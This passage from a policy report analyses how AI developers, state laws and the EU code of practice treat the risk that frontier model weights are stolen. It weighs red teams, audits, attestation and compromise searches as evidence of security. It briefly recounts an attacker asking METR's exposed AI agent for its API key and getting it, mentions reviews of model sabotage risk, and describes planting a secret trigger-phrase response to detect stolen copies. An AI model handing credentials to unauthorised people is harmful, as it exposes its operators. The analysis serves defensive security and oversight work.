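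At least one developer has suggested a wider definition. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a legislative framework that lists the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no harm results. This would make known thefts reportable but would not help with undetected ones, which are the main reason for having a default.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028, making it the first of the three state laws that does not leave the judgment entirely to the developer. How much this changes the default depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, a weak plan faithfully carried out will pass, and the law will still presume protection. If the auditor also had to decide whether the measures would stop a stated class of attacker, the burden of proof would shift to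 the developer. Until the first audits, Illinois is in the same position as California.

**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 explains one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the law.

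Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They must take measures that meet this goal or explain how their alternatives achieve the same ends. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also report a serious security breach involving the weights within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been harmed.

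The code asks the developer to justify its security to a regulator that can disagree. If a European official and the developer could not agree on whether the security was adequate, the developer could not rely on the absence of a known breach, because the developer has the duty to justify its security. The code is therefore the closest of these texts to presumed compromise. But it still lets the developer choose most of the attackers it will try to stop, and it does not require the developer to assess the model as though an attacker it did not plan to stop already had it.

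The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. This follows the marginal risk argument. The exemption may be too broad if it depends on general ability, because a closed model that is worse overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

### The default in each text

The last column applies the report's two defaults to what each text requires when the evidence about security is inconclusive.

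| Text | What the developer must provide | Who decides whether it is enough | Default when the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A documented case, or limits on release and training | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Presumed compromise for attackers in scope, which a self-assessment can lift |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A public report, with a strong argument recommended | The same two people, with outside review in some cases | Presumed protection for attackers in scope; admitted exposure to the rest |
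| OpenAI, 2025 | Internal evidence that controls meet its standard | Its leaders, overseen by a board committee | Presumed compromise at High capability, which a self-assessment can lift |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A response matched to a recommended RAND level | Its internal governance bodies | Presumed protection, since the levels are recommendations |
| Meta, 2025 | Limits on access and protections against theft | Its senior managers | Presumed protection |
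| xAI, 2025 | A statement that its security is sufficient | xAI | Presumed protection |
| California and New York | A description | The developer, subject to penalties for breaking the rules | Presumed protection |
| Illinois | A description, with a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer, and later an auditor | Presumed protection, unless auditors must judge whether the security is adequate |
| EU code of practice | A justification | The developer first, then the AI Office | Presumed compromise for the attackers in the developer's stated goal |

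The presumption of compromise in Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's makes a difference inside each company. Security staff who doubt the defences can hold up a release by declining to sign the case, whereas under presumed protection they would need evidence of a breach. The entries for these policies may still look too generous, because a company can lift the presumption by satisfying itself. Outsiders see the same announcement under either presumption, that the company has met its standard.

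## What outside evidence could lift the presumption

Outside evidence counts against a presumption of compromise only if a secure developer, meaning one whose defences would stop a stated class of attacker, is much more likely to produce it than an insecure one. A developer's own claim to be secure doesn't meet this condition, because developers with weak defences can make the same claim. Evidence from outsiders can also fail to meet it if insecure developers can obtain that evidence too.

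Suppose an assessor thinks a developer is equally likely to be secure or insecure, and the developer then passes a check that 90% of secure developers and 50% of insecure ones would pass. Out of 100 developers of each kind, 90 secure and 50 insecure ones would pass, so the chance that this one is secure rises from 50% to 90/140, or 64%. If the developer instead passes a harder check that 80% of secure developers and 5% of insecure ones would pass, the chance rises to 80/85, or 94%. Twice as many secure developers would fail the harder check, but passing it is much better evidence, because a secure developer is 16 times as likely to pass it as an insecure one, compared with 1.8 times for the easier check.

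Few people who know the field would give a developer a 50% chance of stopping a leading state. If the assessor starts from 10%, the harder check raises the chance only to 64%, and the easier one only to 17%.

The confidence needed to lift the presumption depends on the harm a theft would do. In the main example of "Which mistake costs more", the assessor should presume compromise when the probability of theft is above 4.8%. Suppose an insecure developer has a 30% chance of losing its weights while the model is in use, and a secure one has almost no chance. If the assessor is 64% confident that the developer is secure, the probability of theft is about 11%, so the presumption stays. At 94% confidence, the probability is just under 2%, and the assessor can lift the presumption.

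These figures assume that the assessor sees every result. An insecure developer that commissions four of the harder checks has a 19% chance of passing at least one, while a secure developer almost always will. If developers publish only the best of the four results, a pass raises the chance that the developer is secure from 50% to 84%, instead of to 94%. Developers should therefore announce a check before it begins. Several easy checks add less evidence than they seem to, because three firms that read the same policy documents will tend to miss the same things.

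### Hard to steal now, or not yet stolen

The presumption concerns exposure, so evidence that the model weights are now hard to steal is directly relevant. If the weights are older than the defences, the assessor also needs evidence that nobody stole them before the defences were in place.

Nobody has measured how often secure and insecure developers pass each kind of check, so the ranking below is a judgement. The checks are listed from most to least useful against criminal syndicates. The last column shows how much changes when the attacker is a leading state's intelligence service.

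| Evidence | Question it bears on | Value against criminal syndicates | Value against a leading state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent red team playing the attacker class | Is theft hard now? | High, if its attempts resemble real attacks | Limited, since testers lack a state's means |
| Audit with deep access | Is theft hard now? | High | Limited at the levels available today |
| Search for past intruders | Has theft occurred? | Moderate, if the logs are complete | Low |
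| Hardware attestation | Is theft hard now? | Moderate, for the machines it covers | Low on current chips |
| Penetration test | Is theft hard now? | Modest | Very low |
| Government intelligence | Has theft occurred? | Low | Moderate, and better than the alternatives |
| General certificates | Is theft hard now? | Low | Almost none |
| Tests of rival models | Has theft occurred? | Low | Almost none |

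### Certificates

Companies often reassure customers with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls against general criteria. A Type I report covers how the controls were designed on one date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing security risks. Neither requires evidence that a criminal gang could not copy a file of several terabytes.

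A careless developer with a competent compliance department can get both, so they resemble the check that 90% of secure developers and 50% of insecure developers pass. Failing such a check is more informative than passing it. If the assessor started from even odds, a developer that fails has a 17% chance of being secure.

The evaluator METR earned a SOC 2 Type I certification for its security controls, but in August it described how an attacker had bypassed them. According to METR (2026), a researcher put an AI agent on a personal rented server in March, and a software flaw silently turned off the login. The attacker found the server, asked the agent for the key it used to access AI models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model usage. METR was accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages, and it received no bill that would have revealed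 the theft because a developer had given it the credits for free.

The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker reached nothing sensitive. But the server was outside METR's infrastructure, so an examiner checking the organisation's official systems would probably not have looked there. A developer's weights could leak in the same way, through a copy that a researcher made for convenience.

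### Penetration tests and red teams

In a penetration test, a developer hires specialists to look for ways into a set of systems, and usually chooses the systems and the time allowed. The testers report the flaws they find, and the developer fixes them. This is useful, but an insecure developer can then truthfully state that it has had a penetration test and fixed every flaw the testers found, even though flaws remain in systems the testers never examined.

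A red team exercise is better evidence if the team has a goal, such as copying the weights, and is free to pursue it as a stated class of attacker would. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, standards for red teams matched to particular adversaries came second for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers could profit from this result, so RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for bias. The ranking implies that no accepted standard exists yet, so two developers that both report passing a "red team" may have faced very different opponents.

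Suppose a team playing a criminal syndicate makes ten separate attempts to take the weights and fails every time. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The ten failures therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the success rate. In general, after n failures the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Thirty failures lower it to 9.5%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Even a 5% rate is uncomfortable, because a gang that tried ten times would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

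An assessor who already knows something about the defences can learn more from the ten failures than an upper bound. Suppose a real syndicate would succeed in 1% of attempts against a secure developer and 20% against an insecure one. If the red team is as good as a syndicate, a secure developer would withstand all ten attempts 90% of the time and an insecure one 11% of the time, so an assessor who starts from even odds would end up 89% confident that the developer is secure. If the red team is weaker and would succeed in only 5% of attempts against the insecure developer, that developer would withstand all ten 60% of the time, and the same failures would raise the assessor's confidence only to 60%.

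The attempts also have to differ from one another. Ten versions of the same fake login page are closer to one attempt than to ten, and no number of them would test the defences against a bribed technician in a data centre. Red teams cannot lawfully bribe or threaten people, but a developer can give the team an ordinary employee's account and let it start from there, as if the bribe had worked. The exercise should include the cloud companies that hold the weights. It should also let the team use AI agents, since the attackers who probed METR's systems in May relied on them heavily.

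The developer can run the test without exposing the real weights by putting a dummy file of the same size in the same kind of storage and seeing whether the team can get it out. If the security staff don't know about the exercise, it also measures how often they notice an attempt, which is the hardest thing to estimate when deciding how much weight to give the absence of a known breach. If they caught eight attempts out of ten, the estimate would be 80%, though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The estimate would also apply only to attackers who are as easy to notice as the team.

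A successful attempt is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If the testers get the file out, the weights are exposed to that class of attacker, whatever certificates the developer holds.

### Audits and assurance levels

A red team tests whether particular attacks work, while an auditor can look for a personal server, a forgotten backup or a rule that nobody follows. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that independent bodies use non-public information to verify AI developers' claims about safety and security. They want audits to cover theft of weights, among other risks. Some of them work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR.

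The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The model through its interface, some documents, key staff | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
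| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, safety and security documents, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, tampered monitoring or hardware |
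| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, also several million a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of 2026. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

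Assurance levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. RAND's scale describes which attackers the defences would stop, while the AAL scale describes how much the auditor checked. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor, so a developer that advertises only an assurance level leaves out which attackers it would stop. A useful finding gives both levels, for example that the defences meet SL3 and that the auditor worked at AAL-2.

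The higher assurance levels mostly guard against a company that is deceiving its auditor. A developer has its own reasons to keep thieves out, so carelessness and optimism are more likely problems, and AAL-2 can catch many of those. An AAL-2 auditor compares the written rules with what staff do and looks for failures of basic controls. A developer that faces criminals could reasonably rely on an AAL-2 audit and a red team. The audit would cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is a little over 1% of what RAND says GPT-4 cost to train.

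A leading state is a different case because it might tamper with the monitoring or hardware that the auditor relies on, and even an AAL-3 auditor assumes that the monitoring works. Lifting the presumption for top-priority state operations would therefore take a kind of audit that nobody can yet do.

Brundage and colleagues also describe how an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company's overall security. A developer may guard its public service carefully but leave the storage for its weights comparatively exposed. They note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related secrets stolen, and suspect many more cases. A company also keeps many versions of each model, and may have sent one to a customer's own data centre. A thief needs only the least protected copy, so an auditor of weight security must first ask for a list of every place where the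 weights have been.

Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Presuming compromise by default already has that effect.

### What METR's reviews show

METR's 2026 reviews are the closest working examples. They covered dangers from the models themselves, such as sabotage and the automation of AI research, rather than theft by outsiders, but they are still good evidence of what reviewers can learn from access and what terms companies will accept.

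For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. The value of access is clearest in METR's later review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and wrote that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and one of them never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer the survey allowed was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result would have been consistent with substantial risk.

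METR judged this evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because it had tested the model itself and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of science. A reviewer of weight security could not rely on similar evidence. Customers learn what a model can do by using it, but not whether its weights are easy to steal, so a reviewer who found the developer's case inadequate would have to leave the presumption in place.

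Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public version of the August Risk Report said AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two but added that exceeding two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

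METR spent more time at Anthropic as the year went on. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the latest effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. In October, Anthropic announced it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six has company equipment and office space.

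The limits on publication changed too, though not all in one direction. Anthropic could redact the review of the February report or veto its publication, but did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and none of the four could block the public report. But any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot rule out that another company did. METR also says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

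In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. An audit of weight security would especially need that right, because its evidence would describe the defences and much of it would have to stay secret.

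### Evidence from hardware

Some evidence could come from machines instead of people. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a private key stored inside it to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it is running. Together with confidential computing, this could show that a developer's machines decrypt model weights only inside chips running approved code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied such tools as a way for governments to check on each other. They caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that someone who extracted a chip's key could fake its statements.

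Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A perfect report from 10,000 chips would not reveal a copy on a backup server. The technology is young, too. Brundage and colleagues mention a test of evaluations inside secure chips that involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. They also suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, to prevent secret training while still letting the chips answer users. Such a limit would slow the theft of a model too. At 1 megabyte a second, a cluster could send out about 250,000 tokens a second, but stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days even if the thief used the whole connection. A thief who used only 5% of it to avoid attention would need about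 15 months.

An inspector can check a limit on how fast data can leave a site by visiting, reading the settings, and trying to send data faster than the limit allows. An insecure developer would find it hard to fake the results, so a verified limit passes the likelihood test better than most controls on a list. The limit does not stop someone from carrying data out on a disk.

### Evidence that nobody has taken the weights

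A search for past intruders, which security firms call a compromise assessment, gives the most direct evidence of whether a developer has already been compromised. Investigators go through logs and machines for traces that the developer's own monitoring missed. After the theft of its key, METR investigated, then had its security consultant, Calif, check the findings and run a separate search.

A developer that has lost nothing should always pass a competent search, so the value of passing depends on how many thefts the search would miss. To be as convincing as the check that 80% of secure and 5% of insecure developers pass, the search would have to find 94% of past thefts. It may manage that against criminals in the period the logs cover, but hardly against a state service that entered long before the surviving logs begin.

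An intelligence agency could settle whether a model had been stolen if it heard thieves discussing the model or saw it in use. The agency's silence is weak evidence that no theft occurred, but it would be stronger evidence if the agency had agreed in advance to tell the developer about any sign of theft. Gekker and colleagues call for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which would be a step towards such an agreement. Even a vague warning helps. In May, METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated a tip that hackers were targeting it.

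Developers can also test other companies' models for signs of a stolen copy. Before release, a developer could train its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a rival's model that it suspects is a copy. The same answer would be strong evidence of theft, but a similar style would not, because a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its style without anyone stealing the weights. A different answer would prove little, since a thief might have retrained the model to remove the response. The developer also can't test a copy that a state keeps on private machines.

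### Terms for lifting the presumption

An assessor who lifts the presumption should name the attacker class, the weights and the places where the weights are kept. The assessor should also specify which insiders the class includes, and whether those include staff at the cloud companies. Anthropic and its critic Habryka used definitions of "insider" that differed by thousands of people, and an auditor could not test a claim that leaves that much room for disagreement.

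The presumption should also be lifted only for a fixed period, because defences weaken as staff, software and suppliers change. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a change opens a route to the weights without anyone noticing. An assessor who was 94% confident on the day of the audit should be 83% confident after six months and 74% after a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing slow-moving matters such as security once or twice a year. Twice a year seems better for a model whose theft would do great harm.

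Some changes should end the period early, such as moving the weights to a new cloud company or giving a new group of staff access to them. Switching to a much more capable model should too, even on the same servers, because it may attract attackers who would not have bothered before. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one fails. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed which changes are big enough to count, so the auditor and the developer would have to list them in advance.

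Restoring the presumption in full after every security incident would discourage developers from looking for incidents. If a developer finds an intruder near the weights and reports it promptly, the presumption should return only for attackers who could have used the intruder's route, until an outsider confirms that the developer has closed it and checked who used it. If the developer conceals the incident, the presumption should return for every attacker class until a new audit is complete. Auditors at today's levels rely partly on what the company tells them, so a concealed incident undermines all their findings, including those about unrelated systems.

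In the running example, the assessment is due by the end of the week, which is too soon to start and finish an audit. If an auditor and a red team had already confirmed the expert's view of the defences within the past six months, the assessor could lift the presumption for criminals and keep it for the intelligence service. Otherwise the weights count as exposed to both, however confident the expert is. A developer that wants credit for its security on release day therefore has to commission the evidence while the model is still in training. The evidence is also most useful then, because it can be used to prevent a theft as well as to rule one out.

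### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where financial auditors missed enormous frauds. If leniency let 30% of insecure developers pass instead of 5%, a pass would raise an assessor's confidence that a developer is secure from 50% to only 73%.

Financial regulators treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an auditor that specializes in them could hardly stay under that limit. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also want a public body that can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

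Evaluators depend on AI companies for access as well as money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs companies to give it access, and it admits that this affected the design of its pilot and individual judgements. A reviewer that companies can refuse to invite back is in much the same position as one they can refuse to pay. Having someone other than the company choose the auditor and guarantee its access would solve both problems, but this would probably take a law. Illinois's audit requirement could become a first step.

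The objection is a reason to give client-paid audits less credit, and to publish who paid, who chose the auditor and on what terms. It doesn't justify relying on the developer's own account instead, since the developer has a larger stake in the result than any auditor.

### Secrets that cannot be shared

Auditors may also make theft easier. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluators, including theft of the model, theft of the evaluators' credentials, and access that continues after the work is over. In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for a way to reach advanced models through an organisation with weaker defences than a developer's.

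Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, match each kind of access with controls such as time limits and giving evaluators only what the task requires. They do not conclude that developers should keep outsiders away. Weight security suits this approach well, because an auditor doesn't need to hold the weights to check whether someone could copy them. The auditor can read the network diagrams on the developer's premises and machines, without taking copies.

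The public then has to trust the auditor's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI risk when there are no settled standards, and that nobody can develop standards from opaque judgements. Cotra is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems, where methods of measurement are new. Security testers have decades of practice, so her objection has less force for the security of model weights. It still has some, because RAND never meant its security levels as a pass-or-fail test, and each auditor would have to decide what passing meant.

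An auditor could publish much of the evidence without helping a thief, including the attacker class, the dates, the number and general type of attempts, how many the staff noticed, and who paid. Only the developer and perhaps a regulator would learn which routes nearly worked. The auditor should also be free to state, as in METR's latest reviews, whether its conclusions depend on anything the developer removed.

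### Thefts that happened before the audit

An audit that finds excellent defences in June does not rule out a theft in March. If the weights already existed in March, the assessor's only evidence about an earlier theft is the search for past intruders, which is weak against the most capable thieves. The assessor may therefore conclude that new thefts of such a model are unlikely, but should still assess the harm that an earlier thief could do with a copy.

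The limit is less severe for the next model. If a developer trains it from the start behind defences that an auditor has already checked, the model has no unprotected period that the audit could miss. The developer still needs to search for intruders once before training begins, because someone who broke in earlier may still have access. The thief who took METR's key, for example, also left their own key on the server so that they could return.

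The developer should also avoid building the new model from the old one. Companies often make a model by training an existing one further, and a thief who has the older weights then needs only to repeat the later training, which takes less computing power than starting from scratch. An assessor should therefore ask when the developer began and finished training the weights that a new model started from.
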